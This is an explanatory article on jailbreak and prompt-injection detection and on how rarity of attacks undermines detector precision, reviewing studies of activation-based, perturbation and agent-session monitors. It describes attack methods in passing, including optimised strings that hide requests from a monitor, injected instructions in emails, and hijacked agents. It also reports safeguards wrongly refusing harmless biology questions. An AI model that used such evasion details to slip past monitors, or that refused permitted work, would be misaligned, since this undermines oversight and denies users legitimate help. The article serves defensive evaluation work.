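A model's uncertainty also changes as it processes the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured this in the middle layers using a technique called the logit lens. It takes the activations hₜ of a middle layer at token t and multiplies them by the matrix W that the network normally applies to its last layer:

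pₜ = softmax(W hₜ)

The result is a rough prediction of the next token, as if the network ended at that layer. The entropy of this prediction, Hₜ, gives one number for each token of the prompt.

Average entropy was an unreliable signal, so Nikolenko and colleagues looked at the trend across tokens. Their best measure on two of three models was monotonicity, the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in a given direction. If the entropy goes 5, 4, 4.5, 3, 2, it falls in three of four steps, so the monotonicity for falling entropy is 0.75.

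The experiments compared prompts from three collections of harmful requests with prompts from two collections of ordinary harmless ones. About two thirds of the way through the network, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.94 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 on Gemma-7b. At Gemma's last layer, the mean AUROC fell to 0.57. Harmful prompts tended to have falling entropy on the first two models but rising entropy on Gemma, so an operator would have to check the direction for each model.

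The mean AUROCs fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44 when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where they were written to resemble harmful requests, so the harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on how a prompt is put together rather than on whether it is harmful.

They don't regard this as a failure, because most harmless prompts in ordinary use are routine. A calculation partly supports them. If 10% of harmless prompts resembled those in JailbreakBench and the rest were routine, the AUROC on Llama would be 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.35, or about 0.88. But a disproportionate share of the false alarms would be honest questions about sensitive subjects, such as those from a novelist whose character takes drugs.

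Differences in length and wording may also explain the strong separation from routine prompts. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that both affect a prompt's entropy, and they leave a comparison with perplexity and length to future work. They also didn't check whether the harmful prompts succeeded. Their test counts a blunt harmful request as a positive even if the model would have refused it, so an AUROC of 0.94 isn't evidence that the signal finds working jailbreaks.

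### Disagreement among answers

The mirror-image test for photographs worked because a small change to the image often disrupted an attack. *JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) applies a similar idea to language models, including ones that accept images. The system makes altered copies of a prompt, gets the model's answer to each copy, and flags the prompt if the answers differ in meaning by more than a threshold. It has 18 kinds of alteration, 16 random and 2 guided by the prompt's meaning. By default it combines several, because different alterations expose different attacks.

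The method should detect fragile jailbreaks. If the model complies with some copies of the prompt and refuses others, its answers will range from detailed instructions to a short apology, whereas a harmless question should get roughly the same answer each time.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailGuard on two models that accept images and text. On LLaVA, it caught 86% of the attacks and flagged 35% of the harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, it caught 64% and flagged 52%, and its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing.

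The paper investigated the poor result on Qwen2.5-VL. The model refused every copy of some attacks, so its answers agreed and JailGuard raised no alarm, but the missed alarm was harmless because the model had refused. Other prompts jailbroke the model repeatedly, so its answers agreed again and the attacks went undetected.

JailGuard also raised many false alarms on VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. One of its alterations rotates the picture, which could change the model's answer. Like the scrawled 7, these inputs get varying answers because they are hard, even though they are not attacks. Requests with many good answers might cause the same problem, since two good poems on the same subject may have little in common.

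Fluent jailbreaks often survive rewording. Pratap and colleagues tested a defence that rewords each prompt in seven ways and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are safe. For a given prompt, the votes tended to be either all safe or all unsafe. Rewording preserves a prompt's meaning, including any malicious request that doesn't depend on exact wording. The defence counts votes rather than measuring how much the answers differ, but the result suggests that comparing the answers would miss many fluent attacks.

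Random changes to the characters did no better. With ten altered copies and a majority vote, the share of attacks that succeeded against Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disrupted the model's refusals but left the attack intact. The increase may be partly due to chance, since it was the largest in 30 comparisons. Generating repeated answers also takes longer. In Chen and colleagues' timings, a similar method with ten copies took about four times as long as answering normally.

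### Unfamiliar prompts and malicious prompts

Some detectors learn what harmless inputs look like and flag anything unusual. They don't need examples of attacks, so in principle they can catch new ones. JailDAM, one such detector for models that accept images, did well in its original test. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* then added kinds of harmless inputs that JailDAM had not been trained on, such as questions about medical images. JailDAM's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.57, although it still caught 95% of the attacks. Adding harmless inputs to a test can lower any detector's precision, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless inputs, also fell, from 0.91 to 0.71.

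JailDAM estimates only how probable an input is among honest inputs, whereas the optimal detector of the Neyman–Pearson lemma also uses its probability among attacks. The paper's own method approximates that detector by using examples of both. For a prompt with activations z, one version of the score is

s = d(z, harmless) − d(z, malicious)

where each d is the distance to the 50th-nearest training example of that type. An unfamiliar medical question is far from both groups, so the two distances partly cancel out.

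A version that used Mahalanobis distances reached an AUROC of 0.986 on LLaVA and 0.981 on Qwen2.5-VL. For one large collection of jailbreaks, the test used only a type of attack that was absent from the training data, so this is good evidence that the method can detect some new attacks. However, without training examples, it failed to detect attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation. Five to ten examples greatly improved the results.

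At the paper's thresholds, the Mahalanobis version caught 97% of attacks on LLaVA but also flagged 15% of harmless inputs. On Qwen2.5-VL, it flagged about a quarter of harmless inputs. Half of the test inputs were malicious, and the paper recommends a stricter threshold for real use, with a false-positive rate below 1%. It predicts that the true-positive rate will stay high at that threshold because the AUROC is close to 0.99. Experiments with other detectors suggest that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee a high true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is that low.

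### Thresholds on real users' prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested windowed perplexity and four detectors that read a model's internal activity. MTK compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts. A linear probe is trained on the same reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, the directions in which training on a prompt would change the model's weights. HiddenDetect detects activations associated with refusal. The four detectors are designed to detect signs of a malicious request rather than a likely error, so they should do better than pure difficulty signals.

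To limit false alarms to a share α, they set the threshold so that a share α of a set of harmless prompts scores above it. With α at 5% and 200 Dolly prompts, ten prompts score above the threshold. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring.

Part of the excess could come from estimating a threshold with only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that the rate would rarely exceed about 9% by chance. When they set MTK's threshold with the same number of ToxicChat prompts, the false-positive rate was lower. Real users' prompts had higher scores than Dolly's. Dolly prompts were also among MTK's harmless reference examples, which may have made other Dolly prompts look especially safe.

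Setting MTK's threshold on ToxicChat removed most of the false alarms, but MTK also caught fewer attacks. Across 12 jailbreak families, its average true-positive rate fell from 97% to 57% on Llama 2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama 3. Much of its apparent success had come from a threshold that also flagged a large share of benign prompts.

Keeping false positives to 1% was much harder. The next table shows the results on Llama 3. SAA is a family of attacks that add a template and an optimised string to a harmful request.

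| Detector | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% | Attacks caught at 1% | SAA attacks caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% | 100% |

The linear probe caught 41.6% of attacks on average, the highest average for any internal detector on any of the four models. MTK had the highest AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at the same budget.

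A detector can have a high AUROC and catch almost nothing at a strict threshold. If every attack scores above 93% of harmless prompts and below the other 7%, the AUROC is 0.93, but a threshold that allows 5% false positives misses every attack. Something close to this happened with SAA on Llama 2, where MTK caught 11% of the attacks when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts and all of them when it flagged 7.6%.

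Perplexity was a poor detector overall but caught every SAA attack on three of the four models, even at the 1% budget. It measures how unlikely a text is, and these attacks contain an odd string. The same string seems to hide the request from MTK. In a test with 850 different harmful requests on Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of the attacks with the string and 97% after Tehabsim and colleagues removed it. An operator could therefore catch more attacks by using both kinds of detector, although the false alarms would add up unless the same prompts triggered both detectors.

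MTK's results also depended heavily on its reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 malicious examples with ones that resembled SAA, MTK's detection rate for SAA attacks on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average on the other attack families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered the average on the other families from 47% to 10%. MTK mostly detects departures from the usual pattern of harmless prompts, so what it flags depends on which examples define that pattern.

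The study tested small, fairly old language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the detectors were adapted from published versions, so the table isn't a fair ranking of them. The attackers used only published jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks would probably do better.

### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

Researchers have built sets of hard negatives to test whether a detector responds to malicious intent or only to suspicious wording. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble requests a model should refuse, and MTK includes 200 of them among its harmless reference examples. NotInject contains 339 harmless prompts with words typical of prompt injections.

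*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors on NotInject. These detectors estimate the probability that a text is an attack. Their thresholds were each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from an ordinary test set. On NotInject, ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of the prompts, and the larger and smaller versions of Prompt-Guard-2 flagged 19% and 13%.

The same detectors missed many real attacks. Biswas inserted instructions into emails and tables to change how a language model responds, for example by making it answer in another language. ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 each missed 69% of these injections, and the smaller Prompt-Guard-2 missed 97%. All three missed only between 1% and 14% of ordinary jailbreak prompts.

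He also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking it whether each text contained an injection. It flagged only 3% of NotInject but missed 81% of the hidden instructions. Its AUROC on the hidden instructions was 0.91, so it usually scored attacks above harmless documents, but a threshold chosen on ordinary prompts was far too high for these documents.

Biswas's main concern is how confident the detectors are when they miss an attack. He measures this as the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

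The average was bound to be high because the thresholds were very low: 0.028 for ProtectAI-v2, 0.004 for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 and 0.021 for the smaller one. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than 0.97 for any of the three models. The large number of attacks that scored below such low thresholds is more informative. To catch these attacks, an operator would have to lower the thresholds further and accept more false alarms.

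An ordinary calibration check can hide these misses. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability of an attack and the actual share of attacks. On one set of 60 injections and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the injections alone. A detector that gave every input a probability of zero would have had an overall error of just 60/838, or about 0.07.

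Confident misses also limit what a second review can achieve. If an operator sent uncertain cases to human analysts, as with the phishing detector, the analysts would get texts with a p near the middle of the range. They would not get most of the injections that these detectors missed, because those scored close to zero and so counted as easy inputs.

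## How many flags are attacks when attacks are rare?

An attack detector's precision depends on how common attacks are. Many tests so far have used about as many attacks as harmless inputs, but attacks probably make up a much smaller share of the inputs most operators receive.

Let π be the base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks. Write TPR for the detector's true-positive rate and FPR for its false-positive rate. Flagged attacks then make up a share π · TPR of all inputs, and false alarms make up a share (1 − π) · FPR, so

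precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem. It turns the chance that an attack gets flagged, P(flag | attack), into the chance that a flag comes from an attack, P(attack | flag). The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

flagged attacks / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

The first factor on the right depends only on the traffic and the second only on the detector. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 3% of harmless inputs has a TPR/FPR of 30. It raises 30 correct flags for each false alarm if half of all inputs are attacks, but 333 false alarms for each correct flag if 1 in 10,000 is an attack.

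*PIDS-Bench* (2026) makes this calculation for two prompt-injection detectors. When 10% of inputs are injections, the better detector has a precision of 0.893. With the same threshold, its precision falls to 0.431 when 1% of inputs are injections and to 0.070 when 0.1% are.

### A perfect error detector

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It errs on 90 of the attacks and on 3% of the other inputs. A perfect error detector flags every error and nothing else.

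| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that caused an error | 90 | 90 |
| Failed attacks | 10 | 0 |
| Honest inputs that the model got wrong | 29,997 | 29,997 |
| Honest inputs that the model got right | 969,903 | 0 |

The detector flags 30,087 inputs. The model gets all of them wrong, but only 90 are attacks, so the detector's precision is 100% for errors and 0.3% for attacks.

For half of its flags to be attacks, a detector that catches the same 90 attacks could flag only 90 of the 999,900 honest inputs. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, compared with 3% for the perfect error detector. The detector would have to leave unflagged 29,907 honest inputs that the model got wrong.

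Better error detection can't achieve this. The much weaker detector from the example with 10,000 digits flagged 75% of the errors and 1.5% of the correct predictions. At the same rates here, it would raise about 37,100 flags, of which about 68 would be attacks, a precision of 0.18%. A perfect error detector would raise the precision to only 0.30%. Any further gain has to come from information that separates attacks from ordinary errors.

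A more accurate model would raise the precision, because it would make fewer errors on honest inputs to flag. If the error rate on honest inputs fell from 3% to 1% and the same 90 attacks succeeded, the precision would rise to 0.9%. To reach 50% this way, the model would have to be right on 99.991% of honest inputs.

### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Security researchers faced this problem long before they began defending neural networks. Intrusion detection systems search a computer network's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit these systems. He published an extended version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, in 2000.

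The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when judging the evidence for it. Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

He then imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Each day it produces 1,000,000 log records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which affects about ten records. The base rate is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. He treats every ten records as one event, so the system has to classify 100,000 events a day.

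| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% |

Axelsson concludes that the false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000. The true-positive rate matters much less. Reducing it from 100% to 70% lowers precision by 8 percentage points, while a hundredfold increase in the false-positive rate makes the alarm almost useless.

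Axelsson based his target of at least 50% precision on an assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate. He knew of no experiments on this with security officers, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He also repeated old advice for burglars to get around an alarm system during working hours, because guards used to false alarms are less likely to react if it goes off.

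In 1999, Axelsson doubted that even systems that look for known attack patterns could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. By 2000, he had found published test results to compare with this requirement, and a few of the best detectors came close. Detectors that flagged statistically unusual behaviour, which is closer to what a difficulty signal does, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. He was cautious even about the good results because, in the largest test, the detectors caught far fewer attacks of kinds they had not seen before. The harmless traffic in that test also hardly varied between training and testing, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

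Axelsson acknowledges that the base rate of 2 in 100,000 was a guess. But his argument holds as long as intrusions are very rare compared with ordinary events. He expected them to become an even smaller share of events, because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionately more intruders.

### What later security research made of it

Researchers widely accept the argument, but they don't always apply it. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. They judged the base-rate fallacy to be clearly present in only 10% of the papers. However, more than half of the papers at least partly relied on unsuitable performance measures, such as ones that take no account of how rare attacks are. When they surveyed the papers' authors, 77% agreed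 that the fallacy is frequent in security research. (Only 49 of the 135 authors they contacted replied.)

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculates how many analysts it would take to check a detector's false alarms. He assumes a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. If the detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them, which he considers a good rate for current methods, it raises about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on duty at all times.

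No one would run a system like that, and grouping packets into connections would greatly reduce the number. Erbacher says the problem is less severe for whole sessions. He also cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, 52% of them false. If that is right, many tools in use have a precision near the level Axelsson thought people could barely tolerate, and far above that of the detectors in research papers. The figure of 12 alerts an hour is still useful for smaller cases. At that rate, the 30,087 flags from the perfect error detector would take about 2,500 hours to review, or 28 hours for each attack found.

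Erbacher also found that researchers use the term "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the share of harmless inputs that get flagged, and others mean the share of flags that are false. In the example with 1,000,000 inputs, the first is 3% and the second is 99.7%. Axelsson's papers use the term in both senses.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment service. If a tool returns text containing a prompt injection, the agent may start working for the attacker. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of a finished session and decide whether to send it to an analyst.

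Abbasi and colleagues run most of their tests on a benchmark from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which contains 12,536 sessions written by a language model. The test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 honest ones. One of the detectors is a logistic regression on how often the agent called each tool and ten other features, such as the number of steps and the length of the tools' outputs. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to flag 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data.

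The detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It flagged 77.1% of the hijacked test sessions and 19.2% of the honest ones, so about 80% of its flags in the test set were correct. If only 2% of sessions were hijacked, the formula gives

0.02 × 0.771 / (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.076

or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision would be 0.004.

The table compares this detector with some others. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set.

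| Detector | AUROC | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour features only | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Behaviour features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
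| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The full-text detector had mostly learned how the benchmark was written, so it is only an apparent exception. For example, the number 2026 appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions and fewer than 5% of hijacked ones. On AgentDojo, a separate benchmark of recorded agent runs, the detector's AUROC was 0.52 and it flagged nothing.

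AlignmentCheck, which needs no training, did better on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of the hijacked runs and 3.8% of the honest ones, for a precision of 32% at a 2% base rate. That estimate has a wide margin of error (20% to 59%), and the same monitor's precision on AgentDrift was only 5.4%. With Llama, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo but a precision of 9.6%.

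### Hard for the detector, easy for the agent

Precision also depends on the kind of honest sessions the detector is given. Of the 825 honest sessions in the test set, 600 were ordinary and 225 were hard negatives, which Pinjari and Saint-Germain define as fully legitimate sessions whose content looks suspicious. In one hard negative, the user asks the agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to two colleagues. One email in the thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. Both look like signs of an attack, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company and the agent does only what the user asked.

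The combined detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all honest sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all of them were hard negatives. The mix of honest sessions can change the precision threefold even if the number of attacks stays the same. Prompt filters can be just as sensitive to the mix of harmless prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several filters on the harmless prompts of NotInject, and Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three.

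These hard negatives are hard for the detector but not for the agent, which completes the task correctly. A session would be hard for the agent if the agent were likely to fail without any attacker, for instance by paying the wrong invoice because the user's request was vague. AgentDrift has no category for such sessions, and its instructions for generating ordinary sessions require the agent to complete every part of the task with no extra steps.

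The measured false-positive rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a monitor flags honest mistakes, which an operator would certainly encounter. An agent that pays the wrong invoice has done something the user didn't want, and a monitor like AlignmentCheck might well flag it. If so, precision in practice would be lower than in the table, for the same reason as with the perfect error detector.

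AgentDrift also includes failed attacks, in which the agent reads an injected instruction and refuses to follow it. The combined detector flagged 21.8% of these. Abbasi and colleagues exclude failed attacks from the precision figures, but an operator who wants to know about every attempt would count those flags as correct. The base rate would also be higher, because it would include failed attacks.

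### Why a high AUROC doesn't help

The AUROC compares one random attack with one random harmless input, so adding a million more harmless inputs of the same kind to a test would multiply the false alarms but leave the AUROC unchanged. This makes the AUROC convenient for comparing detectors across test sets with different shares of attacks.

The AUROC also barely responds to the differences that matter most when attacks are rare. For a detector that only outputs "flag" or "no flag", with ties counted as half,

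AUROC = (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2

The perfect error detector in the example has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.03, so its AUROC as an attack detector is 0.935. Reducing the FPR to 0.00009 at the same TPR raises the AUROC only to 0.950, but it raises the precision from 0.3% to 50%. This is because the AUROC depends on the difference between the two rates, while precision depends on their ratio, which rises from 30 to about 10,000.

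The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the base rate in the test set. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) evaluated prompt-injection detectors on a mixture in which 88.2% of the inputs were attacks. Random guessing would score about 0.88 on that mixture, and the paper attributes its high scores partly to the large share of attacks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors caught only 0.9% to 12.5% of the attacks. If 1% of inputs were attacks, about one in nine flags from the best of these detectors would be an attack.

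Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read agents' sessions. In test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, the attacks and anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the sessions, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold before testing, reporting precision at several stated base rates, and describing the honest inputs. Arp and colleagues suggest computing the AUROC only over false-positive rates that an operator could accept.

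Balanced tests are still useful for choosing between detectors. If two detectors have fixed thresholds, the one with the higher TPR/FPR has the higher precision at every base rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), which compares systems for spotting made-up citations in scientific papers, uses this point to defend benchmarks. But it puts GPT-5.1's precision at only 4.0% when the base rate is 2%.

The size of the test set is a more basic limitation. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.009%, a tester needs about 33,000 honest inputs with no false alarms. The full-text detector flagged none of 825 honest sessions, which is consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.4%. If 1 in 10,000 sessions is an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would mean that about 2% of flagged sessions are attacks.

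### What if attacks are common?

Attacks can be more common than 1 in 10,000 inputs. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 3%, half of the flags are attacks when about 1 input in 31 is an attack. A bank that criminals target, or any service during a concentrated campaign, could well exceed that rate. If 5% of inputs were attacks, the precision of the perfect error detector would be 61%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict harmful behaviour before it happens, cites earlier studies for an estimate that about 8% of real user queries to language models are malicious. At that rate, the perfect error detector would have a precision of 72% and the detector of hijacked agents 26%. But a malicious query is not always an attempt to make the model fail, and *PreAct-Bench* uses the 8% only as a stand-in for the rate it needs. Even at this fairly high base rate, none of the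 models it tested had both good precision and few misses.

An operator can also raise the base rate by filtering the traffic first. About 2% of the uncertain samples that the commercial phishing detector sent to analysts were adversarial, probably a much larger share than in the original stream. If a second detector had a TPR/FPR of 30 on ordinary traffic and kept that ratio on these samples, about 40% of its flags would be attacks. The ratio might be lower, because inputs that were difficult for the first detector may also be difficult for the second.

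The base rate also depends on whether the operator counts tool outputs or sessions. An agent may read dozens of outputs in one session, and an attacker needs to plant an instruction in only one of them, so the base rate is lower per output than per session. When a system screens every output, most of them are harmless, so *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how often a whole task gets at least one flag. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, independently of one another, a session with 20 harmless outputs has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

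In practice, the true base rate is seldom known. One way to estimate it is to subtract the expected false alarms from the observed flags. If q is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, then

π = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example with 1,000,000 inputs, q is 3.0087%, which gives the correct base rate of 0.01%. But if the operator believed the false-positive rate was 2.9% when it was 3.0%, the estimate would be 0.125%, more than twelve times the true rate. A small change in the non-adversarial inputs, caused for example by a new group of customers, could therefore look like a wave of attacks.

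Counting known cases is not much easier. *HALLMARK* cites a finding that 53 of 4,841 papers at a large conference contained made-up references. For a checker that examines one reference at a time, the relevant rate is the share of references that are made up, which must be well below the share of papers affected. Attackers also choose when to attack, so last month's rate may be a poor guide to this month's.

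### False alarms from deployed safeguards

Companies that run language models have published some figures from real use, but seldom all the figures the formula requires. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that guard Claude, Anthropic's language model, against jailbreaks. On 5,000 conversations sampled from ordinary use, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals.

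This rate is much lower than in most of the experiments above, but it would still mean 3,800 extra refusals in 1,000,000 conversations. If 100 of those conversations were attacks and the classifiers caught them all, fewer than 3% of the extra refusals would be attacks. The actual precision could be higher or lower, since the share of attacks in the sample is unknown.

Anthropic has also published results for Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each command. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who receive many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, much as Axelsson expected of security officers. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. A quick check examines every action, and a slower check that reasons for longer examines only the actions that the quick check flags.

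According to gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions, and the full two-stage system wrongly flagged 0.4%. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* adds that the full system missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager agent behaviour. At those rates, half of the flags would be correct if about 1 action in 200 were overeager. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. None of those cases involved an attacker, so the figures describe how well the system catches the agent's own mistakes.

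Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has stricter safeguards that can send questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to a less capable model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* quotes Anthropic as saying that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Anthropic estimates that a separate restriction, on the development of advanced language models, affects about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

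A false-alarm rate averaged over all traffic can hide large differences between groups of users. In a small unofficial test, seconds0 gave Fable 5 a set of 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including every question about high-school biology and 73% of those about virology, but none about mathematics. A biology student would therefore see far more false alarms than the average suggests. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards also disrupted independent tests of the model, lowering its score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%.

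Anthropic acknowledged that legitimate biology users would experience many false positives. It said it had deliberately set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. This is a reasonable argument for accepting low precision. By the earlier rule for blocking a sender, acting on a flag with a 0.3% chance of being an attack is worthwhile if stopping an attack does more than 333 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. That may well be true when a flagged question is sent to a weaker model, since this does little harm. Closing accounts would be much harder to justify, because 333 innocent people would lose theirs for each attacker who did.

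Companies can also reduce false alarms after release. Kelly says in a post on a software vendor's website that the computer-security safeguards of Fable 5.1, the next version, produce 60% fewer false positives than its predecessor's. If they still catch as many attacks, there are 2.5 times as many correct flags for each false alarm. The same improvement would raise a precision of 0.3% to about 0.7%.

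## What else can separate an attack from an honest hard case?

An operator can combine a difficulty flag with other evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds. If the base rate of attacks is π, the odds of an attack before the flag are π / (1 − π), and a flag multiplies them by TPR / FPR, the detector's likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 inputs is an attack, so the odds of an attack are 1 to 9,999. An error detector flags 90% of attacks and 3% of honest inputs, so its flag multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the chance of an attack to about 0.3%. A second detector examines the sender instead of the input, and flags 90% of attacks and 0.3% of honest inputs. Its flag alone multiplies the original odds by 300, which gives a chance of about 3%. If the two flags are independent, both together multiply the odds by 9,000, which gives a chance of about 47%.

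Independence here means that honest inputs with an error flag are no more likely than other honest inputs to get a sender flag, and that the same holds among attacks.

### Flags that overlap

In 1,000,000 inputs that include 100 attacks, about 30,000 honest inputs get an error flag and about 3,000 get a sender flag. If the flags are independent, about 90 honest inputs get both, along with 81 attacks. But if all 3,000 honest inputs with a sender flag also have an error flag, only 81 of the 3,081 inputs with both flags are attacks, or 2.6%.

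The sender flag still has a ratio of 300 over all traffic. But among inputs with an error flag, it now picks out 90% of the attacks and 10% of the honest inputs, a ratio of 9, so the operator should multiply by 9 rather than 300.

False alarms from different detectors tend to overlap because the same unusual honest inputs set off many of them. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors of hijacked agents, and three of these flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary sessions. The one that combined behaviour with tool counts flagged 38.7% of the hard negatives and 11.8% of the ordinary sessions. Suppose a second detector had the same rates and was independent of the first within each kind of session. Then 5.1% of the honest test sessions would set off both, whereas multiplying their overall false-positive rates gives 3.7%. Two detectors that use the same features would probably overlap more.

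Combining several difficulty signals has the same problem. Bahat and colleagues' mirror-image score, for example, tends to rise for both natural errors and errors caused by attacks, so it can't reliably separate the two. If an input has already been flagged as a likely error, a high score may partly repeat the evidence that the model is wrong.

### Is the input clear to a person or to another model?

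People can still read an altered 7 but not a scrawl, so a human check can help rule out ambiguity. But passing the check is weak evidence of an attack, because many honest inputs that confuse a model are clear to people. Of the 300 high-entropy MNIST digits that Weiss and colleagues examined, 282, or 94%, did not seem truly ambiguous. If every attack passes the check and 94% of honest hard inputs do too, passing it multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1/0.94, or 1.06. The factor would be larger if the reviewer also rejected the invalid images among the 282. ImageNet-A is a more extreme case, since people could identify most of its unaltered photographs and DenseNet-121 could identify hardly any.

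An easier check is to run the input through a differently trained model. An attack on one network may depend on details of that network, so another network might get the input right. But models also disagree about honest inputs. Weiss and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks and measured their disagreement as the mutual information between the predicted label and the choice of network. On MNIST, this measure separated both ambiguous and corrupted digits from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.84, and invalid images with 0.88. In *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa was right on nearly half of the examples that BERT got wrong. If a second model corrects half of the honest errors and 90% of the attacks, a correction multiplies the odds that the input is an attack by 1.8.

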